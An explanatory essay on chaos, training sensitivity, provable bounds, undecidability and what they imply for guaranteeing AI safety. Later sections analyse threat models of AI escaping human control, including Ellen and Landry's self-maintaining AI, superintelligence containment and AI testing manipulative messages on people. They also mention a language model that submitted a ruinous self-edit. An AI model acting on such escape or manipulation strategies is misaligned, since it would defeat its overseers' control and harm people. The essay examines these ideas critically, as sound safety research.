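Most updates to an AI assistant start from a trained model, so the results for random starting weights may not apply to them. Kwok and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on fine-tuning, the further training of a trained network. They fine-tuned a larger image classifier, ResNet-50, on a new set of photographs after long pre-training. The barriers were 0.01 or less for changes of up to 1% of the initial scale.

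The weights still moved apart. In one comparison, a change of 0.001% led to a final distance of 39.4, and a change a thousand times larger led to 40.4. The two copies ended in clearly different places within what appears to be the same valley. The distance between weights alone would make this fine-tuning look highly sensitive.

Language models were less predictable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a text-reading model, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. The version with the most pre-training had the highest barriers on two tasks. On one of them, judging whether a passage answers a question, it was also the most accurate after fine-tuning, at 91% against 84% for the version with the least pre-training. A model can therefore improve at a task while its fine-tuning becomes more sensitive to small changes.

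Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo, a text-generating model with about a billion weights, on mathematics problems, and it too became less stable with more pre-training. They suggest that long pre-training may fit a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this. Each fine-tuning result is an average of only two runs.

### Measured Lyapunov exponents

Jiménez-González and colleagues measured exponential growth directly in a network with 50,890 weights that classifies handwritten digits. They trained it on all the images at once with a constant step size, which made training deterministic after the random start. They also trained five copies from each of 50 random starting points, changing every initial weight by at most 10⁻⁸.

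At a step size of 10, the distance between copies grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then levelled off. The average exponent was about 0.68 per step, so the distance nearly doubled with each step. At small step sizes the exponent was not positive. Step sizes of 1 to 10 are unusually large, but the network reached 90% accuracy fastest at about 7.5, where almost every starting point showed exponential growth. At a step size of 20 the network did not seem to learn anything useful.

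The same researchers studied this network again in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026). They summarised the whole network by one number at each training step and found a similar pattern of exponents. For each step size, they also compared the end points of 26 runs with nearly identical starts. The end points lay close together at small step sizes and spread out markedly at step sizes from about 7.5. This supports the first result but isn't an independent replication.

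Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, and that the curves for small and large changes were almost indistinguishable. For the curves to be this close, the small changes must have grown by a much larger factor than the large ones, probably very early. A short burst of exponential growth at the start could explain this, but the published curves do not establish that one occurred.

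### What "chaotic" means in these studies

Two runs can end far apart without chaos. Suppose two copies of the toy assistant start on opposite sides of the boundary between two basins, one with a share of 0.5000001 honest corrections and the other with 0.4999999. Their difference grows by about 50% each week, and by week 40 one copy almost always corrects mistaken users while the other almost never does. The runs are not chaotic, because both copies have settled and any small disturbance now dies out.

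A loss barrier at the end of training could result from either this case or chaos. A network with random starting weights may lie close to many such boundaries, which would be enough to explain why a single weight can determine where it ends up.

The usual definition of a Lyapunov exponent also averages over unlimited time, whereas training stops. In Kwok and colleagues' main experiment, the step size shrinks steadily towards the end, so the two copies eventually stop moving whatever happened earlier. The exponent of 0.68 describes about 30 steps, so Jiménez-González and colleagues call the behaviour a chaotic transient. Only the one-weight example is chaotic in the full sense.

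| System | What happens to a small difference |
|---|---|
| One weight, η = 2 | Triples per step on average, with no end to the chaos |
| Digit reader, step size 10 (Jiménez-González and colleagues) | Nearly doubles per step for about 30 steps, then levels off |
| Small transformer at the edge of stability (Farid) | Grows by at most 1.9% per two steps |
| ResNet-20 (Kwok and colleagues) | Leads to a different valley if introduced at the start; growth is not exponential |
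| VGG-16 (Zhou and colleagues) | Leads to a different valley if introduced early; no exponent reported |

The digit reader and the small transformer differ in size, task and step size, so the gap between their growth rates does not show which is more typical. Neither result gives the exponent for a modern language model, which trains on small batches with a step size that changes over time.

### Does the behaviour differ too?

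For safety, different weights matter only if they lead to different behaviour. Overall performance barely varied in Kwok and colleagues' image experiments. Across all the settings they tried for the small classifiers, average accuracy on new images was between 88% and 90%.

An evaluator could use one network's error rate to predict that of a second, independently trained network, but could not predict which images the second would get wrong. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Jiang and colleagues that two such networks disagree on about as many test images as each gets wrong. If this holds for a network with 89% accuracy, two runs would disagree on about 1,100 of 10,000 images, and at most half of one network's mistakes would reappear as the same wrong answer in the other.

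The same may be true of an assistant's honesty or its refusal of dangerous requests, but accuracy is a favourable case because training rewards it directly, which pushes every successful run towards a similar score. Training doesn't directly reward behaviour in situations that the training data don't cover, so runs could differ more there.

None of these five studies measured flattery, refusals or deception, and none compared assistants whose training differed only in the random seed. The closest result is about whether training works at all. In Farid's transformer, training with a step size of 1.68 worked with one seed and diverged with another, but changing the seed changed the training data as well as the starting weights.

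A direct test would be to train many copies of an assistant with different seeds and run the same safety evaluation on each. If one seed in twenty produced a harmful habit, developers would need to train 59 copies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A developer who trains one model and evaluates it thoroughly still doesn't learn how another run of the same recipe would turn out.

Sensitivity also complicates repairs. If developers remove a harmful example from the first batch of training data and train again from the beginning, the new model will differ from the old one in many ways unrelated to the example, and the earlier safety results may not carry over. Restoring a saved copy, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, avoids this problem because it brings back the exact weights that testers had examined. Whether further training can bring back the behaviour without the original weights is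 a separate question.

### Text generation

Small differences might also grow while a language model writes, because an early change of wording could alter everything that follows. Farid says the Lyapunov exponent of this process has not been measured, though he cites two studies from 2026 that come close to measuring it. Jones replaced each chosen token with an average over the possible next tokens, which makes generation a smooth map, and found positive exponents over limited stretches. Jaca and colleagues reported that models' internal states during step-by-step reasoning depend sensitively on starting conditions.

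Ordinary text generation doesn't fit the definition well. Two texts cannot differ by an arbitrarily small amount, because the smallest change is one token. A slight change in the model's internal numbers disappears if the model still picks the same token. Random sampling is another difficulty, because two continuations of the same text will usually differ anyway.

Without random sampling, a language model may repeat itself rather than behave chaotically. When Farid made GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, always choose its most probable next token, it fell into a repeating loop within 320 tokens for 37 of 40 prompts. Larger models may behave differently. Researchers could change one word of a prompt, continue both versions using the same random numbers, and record how quickly the two texts diverge in meaning. This would measure a kind of sensitivity that matters to users, though the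 result would not strictly be a Lyapunov exponent.

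## Does chaos rule out guarantees?

Chaos rules out long forecasts of a system's exact path, but many guarantees don't need one. A chaotic system can provably stay inside a fixed region, have predictable averages and respond to small corrections. Chaos mainly rules out guarantees about which attractor a system will end up on, and guarantees that a single rare event would break.

### The exchange of May 2002

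On 3 May 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list about whether a self-improving AI would keep its top-level goals. In *Re: supergoal stability* (2002), Yudkowsky quotes Goertzel's position and answers it.

Goertzel compared the stability of goal systems to that of weather systems. He wrote that heuristic arguments about weather stability were popular until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s, and that nobody could yet predict the stability of a particular weather system in detail. He expected intuitions about goal systems to be just as unreliable, and he thought the real study of their stability would begin only when researchers could experiment with AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees.

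Yudkowsky replied that a self-improving mind chooses its changes and should not be thought of as a "complex nonlinear dynamical system". He argued that anyone who sees only random drift is missing the forces that make the changes more than random. If the designers had done their job, he said, an observer would see a mind that understands philosophy and is trying to improve itself.

Goertzel's argument is a good reason to distrust heuristics, but it leaves open whether a proof could succeed where they fail. It also conflates predicting in detail what a system will do with establishing limits on what it can do. Forecasters cannot predict whether it will rain in London on a given afternoon three months from now, but they can be sure that the temperature will not reach 80°C.

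Yudkowsky's reply doesn't establish whether the mind's choices would be good enough. An agent that makes choices still has a state and an update rule, which includes those choices. They might correct errors in its goals, as a thermostat corrects a temperature, but that has to be shown. The language model that tested its own edits 18 times and then submitted a ruinous one also chose its changes. The reply also doesn't address chaos, which is deterministic and so isn't random drift.

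More than twenty years later, in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), Goertzel was still looking for at least probabilistic guarantees.

### A chaotic system that provably stays in bounds

Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict a system's path, as Ganguly (2025) notes, but much remains provable beyond that horizon. Lorenz's own model is an example. It is a simplified description of air heated from below, with three variables:

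x' = 10(y − x)

y' = x(28 − z) − y

z' = xy − (8/3)z

Two copies that start 10⁻¹⁰ apart typically bear no resemblance to each other after about 25 units of time. To show that neither copy can escape to infinity, let V be the squared distance from the point (0, 0, 38):

V = x² + y² + (z − 38)².

In the rate of change of V, the terms in xyz and xy cancel, which leaves

V' = −20x² − 2y² − (16/3)z(z − 38).

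The last term is positive only when z is between 0 and 38, so V can rise only in a limited region. Adding 2V to both sides and finding the largest possible value of the right-hand side gives

V' ≤ −2V + 3,081.

V therefore falls whenever it is above about 1,541, which corresponds to a distance of 39.3 from the point. A ball of radius 40 around the point is a trapping region, and a path that starts 1,000 units away enters it in less than five units of time. V is not a Lyapunov function in the strict sense, because it can rise inside the ball, so it proves ultimate boundedness rather than convergence.

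The bound also holds under disturbances. A persistent push of size 1 changes the path completely but raises the bound on the eventual distance only from about 39.3 to 39.8, whatever the push's direction and however it varies. By contrast, the adaptive reactor controller's motion was regular, but a constant push drove its gain up without limit.

The guarantee is useful only if every state in the ball is acceptable. A designer who needs x to stay below 15 cannot get that guarantee, because x swings between about −20 and 20 in simulations, and the proof shows only that x stays below 40. For a learning AI system, chaos would not matter if the designer had a suitable V and a region in which all behaviour is acceptable, but the difficulty is to find them.

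### Predictable averages

An *invariant distribution* is a probability distribution over states that the dynamics leave unchanged. We can work out one for the map x → 4x(1 − x) by hand. As before, writing x as sin²(πθ) turns the rule into θ → 2θ, and only the fractional part of θ matters. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After one step, the values in any short interval have come from two intervals, each half as long, so the distribution is still uniform.

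In terms of x, the probability of being above 0.9 is 20.5%. For almost every starting point, a single path also spends that share of its time above 0.9 in the long run. Someone who measures x to ten decimal places can therefore predict how often it will exceed 0.9 over the next million steps, even though they can't predict its value 40 steps from now. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) shows for this family of maps that the record of visited states converges to a fixed curve even though nearby paths separate.

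The words "almost every" allow for exceptions, such as a path that begins at exactly 3/4 and stays there for ever. A system with several attractors also has several invariant distributions, so its averages depend on which basin it starts in, as they do for the toy assistant.

A small error in the rule can also make the calculated averages wrong. If the multiplier is 3.83 instead of 4, x settles into a cycle of three values instead of behaving chaotically, and it spends a third of its time near 0.957. A trapping region, by contrast, remains a trapping region if the error is small enough.

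Rudd-Jones and colleagues apply the idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent estimates its future reward. Suppose each step can double the difference between two states, and the agent discounts future reward by a factor of 0.9 per step. The standard upper bound on the difference in reward between two nearby starts then grows 1.8-fold with each step of planning. Noise can blur the next state enough that the probability distributions from nearby starts stay close. If noise reduces the factor of two to one, the bound stops growing, and the distributions of total reward differ by at most ten times what a single step could cause.

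The theorem by Rudd-Jones and colleagues requires that noise. In a fully observed deterministic system, the factor stays at two and the condition fails, as they acknowledge. They argue that sensor errors, exploration and incomplete information supply enough randomness in most practical problems, but a designer would have to check this for the system in question.

### Steering a chaotic system

Romeiras, Grebogi and colleagues point out in *Controlling Chaotic Dynamic-Systems* that a chaotic attractor contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits. Each is a cycle that would repeat for ever if nothing disturbed it, but small deviations from it grow. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) that small, timed changes to one adjustable parameter can hold a system on such an orbit. The operator picks an orbit, waits until the system passes close to it, and then applies a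 small correction at each step.

One of the simplest unstable orbits of the map x → rx(1 − x), with r normally equal to 4, is the resting point at x = 3/4. Near this point, each step multiplies a deviation e by about −2. Raising r by a small amount p increases the next value by about 3p/16. If the operator sets p = 32e/3, the two effects cancel and the next value is close to 3/4.

Suppose the operator can change r by at most 0.1. The correction is then strong enough only when x is within about 0.009 of 3/4, and the chaotic motion brings it there after roughly 70 steps on average. A deviation of 0.009 shrinks to 0.0008 in one step and to 0.000005 in the next. The corrections shrink with it, so keeping x near 3/4 soon requires almost no change to r.

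The operator has to know where the orbit is, how fast errors grow near it and how much changing the parameter moves the system. Ott and colleagues reconstruct the state from successive readings of a single quantity, so the method works without equations for the system. Within months, another group had used it to switch a physical system between two cycles at will.

The operator also has to keep measuring x. If each reading is wrong by up to 0.002, x still stays within about 0.005 of 3/4 for as long as the corrections continue. A forecast based on only one such reading is useless after about nine steps. Control lasts longer because the operator takes a new reading before the error in the last one has had time to grow.

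This fails if the corrections come too late. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) deals with systems that change as fast as the equipment can respond by calculating each correction one or more cycles ahead. In the example, each cycle of delay doubles the error left after the correction. According to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, the controller must in general be able to act on the same kinds of thing that the chaos amplifies, and faster than the *Lyapunov time*, the time an error takes to grow about 2.7-fold.

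The digit-reading network trained with very large steps had a Lyapunov time of about one and a half training steps. Keeping its 50,890 weights on a particular path would require an intervention at nearly every step and a way to measure deviations in every direction. Keeping its accuracy above 85% might require far less intervention and measurement.

The same distinction arises in a dispute about pinball. In *You can't predict a game of pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce off a disk, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disk after 12 bounces. He concludes that chaos limits how well any intelligence can play. But he acknowledges that good players score consistently by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming for ramps where its path is predictable. A commenter argues that the calculation therefore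 doesn't show how high a score is possible, and that fast control, accurate prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another.

### Learners that adapt to one another

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists chaos among the dynamics that could destabilise groups of AI agents. Chaos provably occurs for some simple learners. *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) studies a large population whose members repeatedly choose between two options, each of which gets worse as more people choose it.

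Suppose drivers choose between two roads each day, and the delay on each road is proportional to its traffic. Let x be the share on the first road and b the share at which both roads are equally slow. The drivers learn by *multiplicative weights*, a rule that reduces the weight of each option exponentially in the cost it has just caused. The share then changes according to

x → x / (x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b))),

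where a increases with the number of drivers and with their learning rate.

When b = 0.7, the balanced state attracts nearby states only if a is below about 9.5. Above that, the drivers overreact. At a = 20, there is a three-day cycle in which the first road gets 99.9%, 82.7% and 27.3% of the traffic. Li and Yorke proved that a continuous one-dimensional map with a three-step cycle also has an uncountable set of chaotic starting points. Any two paths from this set come arbitrarily close together and move apart again, infinitely often. This is weaker than a positive Lyapunov exponent for typical starting points, because a random starting point may have zero probability of being in the set.

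Researchers had made learning in small games more stable by letting learners adjust their learning rates. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues let theirs learn faster when both roads have performed about equally and slower when one is clearly better. They prove that this kind of chaos can still persist in large populations. The three-step theorem doesn't apply when the rule keeps changing, so they match sequences of zeros and ones to starting points and show that sufficiently scrambled sequences produce scrambled paths.

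The paper also proves that the traffic ends up inside a fixed interval. For a = 20 and b = 0.7 with a constant learning rate, that interval runs from about 11% to 99.996%. The guarantee holds for all time, but the interval is too wide to be of much use to a road planner.

The average share is much more predictable than the daily share. Each day the logarithm of x/(1 − x) falls by exactly a(x − b), so the sum of the deviations from b equals the logarithm's total fall divided by a. Inside the interval, the logarithm can't change by more than about 12.1, so this sum stays within 0.61 of zero. After 1,000 days, the average share is therefore within 0.0006 of 0.7, however irregular the path.

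### Regret

An average share says little about how well the drivers do. A more useful measure is *regret*, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight, judged against the same sequence of events. For multiplicative weights with K actions, losses between 0 and 1, a learning rate η and T rounds,

regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

The proof follows the sum of the weights of all the actions. In each round, the logarithm of the sum falls by at least η times the learner's expected loss, minus a correction of at most η²/8. The sum also can't fall below the weight of the best action, and the logarithm of that weight falls by only η times the action's total loss. Together, these two facts give the bound. The first term of the bound comes from not knowing the best action at the start, and the second comes from overreacting to each round.

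The best learning rate balances the two terms. For two actions and 10,000 rounds it is about 0.024, and the regret is then at most 59, or about 0.006 per round. The proof makes no assumption about where the losses come from, so it holds even if an opponent chooses them maliciously or they come from other learners in a chaotic system. Sato and colleagues found in 2002 that two players using the continuous-time form of this rule can behave chaotically in a version of rock-paper-scissors. A similar bound holds for that form.

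The drivers at a = 20 have no such guarantee, because their learning rate is hundreds of times too high. Their average delay is proportional to b(1 − b) + (x − b)², so every swing of x away from the balanced share b adds to it. On the three-day cycle, the average share is exactly 0.7, but the average delay is 46% higher than if the traffic had stayed at 0.7. If all the traffic switched back and forth between the roads with the same average share, the delay would be twice the balanced delay. A driver who had stuck to either road would have had only the balanced delay on average, so the extra 46% is regret. With the learning rate that guarantees low regret over 10,000 rounds, a would be about 0.03, and the traffic would settle.

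Low regret is a limited guarantee. A learner can have low regret and still cause harm if every available action is harmful. Regret is also calculated by holding the other learners' behaviour fixed, although they might have behaved differently if this learner had. Finally, a total regret of 59 allows for 59 rounds with the worst possible outcome.

### Basins with no clear edge

The final attractor of a chaotic system can be very hard to predict. Suppose a system reads the decimal digits of its starting number one by one. A 0 sends it to attractor A for good, a 9 sends it to attractor B for good, and any other digit makes it read the next one. Half of all starts end up at each attractor. The first ten digits leave the outcome undecided for about 11% of starts (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Halving that share takes about three more digits, which means measuring the starting number more than a thousand times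 as precisely.

The boundary between these basins is *fractal*, with detail at every scale. By contrast, the toy assistant's basins meet at one point, x = 0.5, so measuring its state twice as precisely halves the share of starting states whose outcome is uncertain. If a fractal boundary separated honest from flattering behaviour, developers could know a model's state to many decimal places and still not know which behaviour it would end up with. The image classifiers whose final valley depended on one weight may have started near such a boundary, or near many ordinary ones.

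If a basin is *riddled*, measuring the system's state more precisely never settles where it will end up. Around every state in the basin, however close, a positive share of states end up somewhere else. A small change to the earlier chaotic gain, which multiplied a deviation by 1.5 or 0.2 equally often, produces a riddled basin. In the changed version, the binary digits of a number θ decide which factor comes next, and a deviation above 1 sends the system permanently to a different attractor.

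Most small deviations still die out, but changing θ by less than one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ can turn any start that recovers into one that doesn't. The change leaves the first thousand digits of θ as they are and alters the ones that follow. If enough of those give the factor 1.5, the deviation grows past 1 and the system does not recover.

The system does not recover from every small deviation here, so no Lyapunov function can prove that it does. Any guarantee has to be probabilistic. For a random θ and a starting deviation of 0.01, the chance of escape is between 0.03% and 0.06%. If 10,000 such deviations occur, each with a new random θ and after the previous one has died away, the chance that at least one ends in escape is about 95% or more.

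### One rare event

Averages also don't help with a safety property that a single violation breaks. Suppose the map x → 4x(1 − x) describes a machine that is destroyed if x exceeds 0.999999. Under the invariant distribution, x exceeds that threshold about once in 1,570 steps. A test of 500 steps would miss the failure roughly three times out of four, and the average of x over those steps would look normal.

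A path that settles at a safe resting point may never go near the dangerous region, but a typical chaotic path eventually enters every region that has positive probability under its invariant distribution, however small that probability is. To guarantee that a disaster never happens, a designer must therefore find a trapping region that excludes the dangerous states or keep steering the system away from them.

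### Does chaos limit what an AI could do?

Some people have used chaos to argue that a superintelligent AI would be less dangerous than it sounds. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) begins with a story in which an AI's words slightly change a person's tone of voice, setting off a long chain of events that ends with deadly factories. No intelligence could plan this, because somewhere along the chain the outcome would depend on details too small to measure.

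The analysis finds that chaos matters most for arguments about how far an AI could surpass humans and about whether it could simulate a particular human brain. More intelligence doesn't help with a forecast that is impossible for everyone. Chaos in neurons typically has a Lyapunov time of less than a second, so an AI may be unable to test manipulative messages on an exact copy of someone to see which works.

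AI Impacts adds that it is hard to prove that systems with many variables are chaotic, and that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or control which chaotic pattern occurs. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also show that humans can't plan. To show that chaos limits an AI, someone would have to show that humans have already found most of what is predictable in the world. A comment on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events.

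These objections to using chaos as a safety guarantee seem right. Chaos rules out long plans that someone sets in motion and then leaves alone, but an AI that watches the results and adjusts, like the operator who held x at 3/4, needs only short forecasts. According to the analysis, much of human behaviour may also be statistically predictable, and persuasion doesn't require a forecast of individual neurons. Overseers face the same limits, so they can't rely on a long simulation of an AI in its exact surroundings to predict what it will do.

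### The argument from a chaotic world

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry draw a much more pessimistic conclusion about a future AI that maintains and extends itself without human help. They argue that a control system could keep the AI's effects safe only by detecting them, modelling their consequences and correcting them. But the AI's parts would affect their surroundings in far more ways than any sensor could detect, and chaos could amplify the undetected effects into large ones. Some of these effects would help the parts that produced them survive and multiply. Since machines tolerate conditions that would kill humans, Ellen and Landry expect this selection to make the planet uninhabitable for people, whatever goals the AI was designed to pursue.

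*Limits to Control*, a page of definitions for this argument, counts an AI as safe if the surrounding conditions it causes stay within the range that humans need to survive. The Lorenz system shows that a system can stay within a bounded region even when its path inside that region is unpredictable. A thermostat keeps a room habitable without tracking the air currents, because it measures the temperature and corrects it, whatever caused the change. The number of unmeasured effects alone therefore doesn't show that control must fail.

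Ellen grants that all control is incomplete and that the question is whether the control available exceeds the control needed. That depends on how fast harmful changes grow, how soon someone notices them and how strongly anyone can respond. Ellen and Landry argue that the control needed outgrows the control available, because monitoring the effects of one piece of code takes several more pieces, which then need monitoring themselves. This argument would be decisive if a controller had to track every effect, but the growth in the number of effects matters less if it has to track only temperature, air, water, food and a limited number of other conditions. That answer is weakest against dangers that are missing from the list or become irreversible before anyone can measure them.

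Chaos isn't evidence for the selection step, which would need separate support. A steady pressure towards conditions that suit machines is easier to detect than chaotic motion because it pushes in one direction. It may also be harder to resist, if the parts that escape correction are the ones that multiply. Whether the pressure would exceed the correction depends on the rate of each, and the argument gives no measured values for either.

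How long a guarantee must hold also matters. *Limits to Control* defines "long term" as for ever in theory and hundreds of years in practice. Over unlimited time, any fixed yearly chance of losing control makes the loss certain, but this is equally true of a world without AI. Over 300 years, a yearly chance of one in 10,000 gives a total chance of about 3%, and one in 100 gives about 95%.

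## Does complexity make long-run behaviour impossible to prove?

No single method can settle the long-run behaviour of every system, but proofs about particular systems are still possible, and a designer can choose a system that makes them easier. People who doubt that such proofs are possible raise two objections that are easily confused. One is that a system with very many interacting parts is almost bound to be unstable. The other is that some questions about the long run are *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm answers them correctly in every case.

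### Large random systems

In 1972 the ecologist Robert May asked whether an ecosystem becomes more stable as it gains species, as many ecologists believed. He imagined S species close to a resting point. Each species on its own would return to rest at rate 1 (its "self-damping"). Any species affects any other with probability C, and the strength of each effect is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The deviations from rest then obey

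x' = (−I + B)x,

where −I stands for the self-damping and B is the table of random effects.

Each eigenvalue of −I + B is the growth rate of one pattern of deviations from the resting point, which is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. When S is large, the eigenvalues of B fill a disc of radius σ√(SC) around zero, and the self-damping shifts the disc one unit in the negative direction. The system is therefore almost surely stable if σ√(SC) is below 1 and almost surely unstable if it is above 1.

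With 1,000 species and C = 0.1, the square root of their product is 10. Multiplying this by a typical effect size of σ = 0.05 gives 0.5, which is below 1, so the system is stable. With σ = 0.12 the result is 1.2, and the system is unstable. Adding species can also make the system unstable, and with σ = 0.05 and the same C, the limit is 4,000 species.

The result depends on the effects being independent. Suppose instead that whenever one part raises another, the second lowers the first by the same amount. The paired effects then cancel, so V, the sum of the squared deviations, changes at the rate −2V. V is therefore a Lyapunov function, however many parts there are and however strongly they interact.

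The system is also stable if its parts are ordered so that each affects only later ones, because every eigenvalue is then −1. But a disturbance can still grow before it dies out. In a chain where each part passes on its deviation to the next with strength 2, a disturbance of size 1 in the first part reaches 128 in the eleventh.

If a network follows the slope of its loss in very small steps, the matrix near a minimum is −H, where H is the table of the loss's curvatures. At a proper minimum all the eigenvalues of H are positive, so the minimum is stable however many weights the network has. A random point on the loss surface would almost never meet this condition, but training moves the network towards points that do. May's criterion is more worrying for systems whose parts were not designed to work together, such as a thousand AI agents that each react to a hundred others.

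Larger systems do take more computation to check. Computing all the eigenvalues for 1,000 variables takes roughly a billion operations, or about a second on a laptop. The number of operations grows with the cube of the number of variables, so a billion weights would need about 10²⁷ operations, which would take 30 years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ per second. Finding just the largest curvature takes less computation.

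### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953. Let P be any property of what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If at least one program has P and at least one lacks it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has P. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as being under 100 lines long.

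No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever issue a harmful command. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w with its output suppressed, then issues a harmful command if M halts. This new program issues a harmful command exactly when M halts on w, so an algorithm that could decide the question for every program would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

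### Simple rules that can compute

A dynamical system doesn't look like a program, but it can act as one. Turing's idealised computer has an endless tape of digits, a head that reads one digit at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Store the digits from the head rightwards in one number, y = 0.b₁b₂b₃…, and the digits to the left of the head in another number, x. If the head writes the digit c and moves one place to the right, the numbers change by

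y → 10y − b₁ and x → (x + c)/10.

Each rule multiplies by a constant and adds a constant. The constants depend on b₁ and the internal state. If each internal state is marked by a different whole-number offset, the region containing the point determines which constants apply. One step of the computer is then one step of a *piecewise affine* map, which applies a fixed linear rule plus a constant within each of finitely many regions.

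Christopher Moore showed in 1990 that even a single particle moving in a suitable three-dimensional landscape can compute in this way. *Undecidable problems* (2012) gives an exact version for piecewise affine maps of the plane. No algorithm can decide, for every such map with rational coefficients and every rational starting point, whether the path ever reaches (0, 0).

This limit applies even when the rule and the starting point are known exactly, whereas the limit set by chaos comes from imprecise measurement. Anyone can compute the path for as many steps as they like, but a path that hasn't reached zero after a trillion steps might still reach it later.

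Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (1999; journal version 2001) extended the result from single paths to stability. They proved that no algorithm can decide global asymptotic stability for all continuous piecewise affine maps in three dimensions. The same holds for saturated linear systems, which multiply the state by a matrix at each step and clip every coordinate to a fixed range. A simple recurrent neural network with fixed weights has this form.

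Papers from 2026 report more classes of system for which stability is undecidable. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) covers a standard industrial method in which the controller repeatedly plans a few steps ahead. According to the same paper, Korda observed that the question stays undecidable for a linear machine controlled by a small neural network. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) covers smooth systems whose equations are polynomials with all terms of the same degree. It also reports that Korda used AI systems to resolve a related conjecture about whether small disturbances stay small.

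These theorems help explain why nobody has a general recipe for Lyapunov functions. Suppose every stable system had a certificate of stability that a computer could check, and every unstable one had a certificate of instability. A computer could then decide whether a system is stable by trying every possible certificate until one fitted. The theorems rule this out, so in each of these classes some systems must have neither kind of certificate.

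Many other systems can be proved bounded. *Automatic Synthesis of Piecewise Linear Quadratic Invariants for Programs* (2014) tested a certificate-finding tool on about 1,000 generated piecewise affine systems with up to four variables and four regions. The tool proved about 300 of them bounded. The others may be unbounded, or bounded in a way the tool couldn't detect. The researchers chose small coefficients to make stability more likely, so the 30% success rate doesn't apply to systems in general.

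### Can a superintelligence be contained?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the argument about harmful commands to AI. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input will harm humans. To extend this result to superintelligence, they assume that the machine's program can simulate any other program, that its input can include any program, and that its language contains an explicit operation that harms humans in finite time. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem for every such case.

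*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre on existential risk, objects that engineers need to understand a particular program, not an arbitrary one. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The response adds that developers could build a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, but accepts that such a system might still be too complicated to predict in practice.

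The objection can go further, because even a machine that runs arbitrary programs may be provably harmless in some respects. A pocket calculator that accepts any program cannot open a door if nothing connects it to the lock, so one proof about the wiring covers every program. The assumption that the machine can perform the harmful operation is false in this case. Such a boundary is much harder to draw for an AI that talks to people, since nobody has a list of the sentences that cause harm.

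Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment strictly, as a control strategy that stops harmful actions *and allows all others*. A cautious filter that blocks everything it can't prove harmless fails that definition, but it never lets harm through if its proofs and its model of the world are correct. They write that even the best case leaves a positive error rate, but all of those errors could be false alarms. Too many false alarms would make the AI useless.

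Other impossibility arguments also start from the most general case. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* claims to prove that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behaviour. Even if that is true, some questions about such a system could still be decidable. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, concentrates on a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution for the hardest case would cover the easier ones. But a proof that the hardest case has no solution wouldn't rule out solutions for the easier ones, and Yampolskiy himself says that a tic-tac-toe program is fully verifiable.

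In the earlier *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy argues that the exact actions of a superintelligence can't be forecast. Anyone who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But he also notes that the developers of a game-playing AI could predict that it would try to win without knowing its moves. He cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld in which the large-scale behaviour of a system is predictable even though there is no shortcut for predicting its details. As with chaos, predicting the large-scale behaviour can be enough for a safety proof.

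### Machines that must halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem and propose designing AI systems to avoid the limit it sets. They assume a computable judge, a function that labels any pair of input and output "aligned" or "not aligned". The judge must accept at least one output for every input and reject at least one output for some input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every AI program whether the judge would always approve. But if a program is sure to halt on every input, and inputs have at most L bits, someone can test every input.

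An ordinary neural network halts because it performs a fixed number of operations, but it has too many possible inputs to test them all. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different 1,000-token prompts. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge during use and replacing any output it rejects with one it accepts. The guarantee then holds by construction and requires only one extra check per output, but someone still has to write the judge, which is now the hard part.

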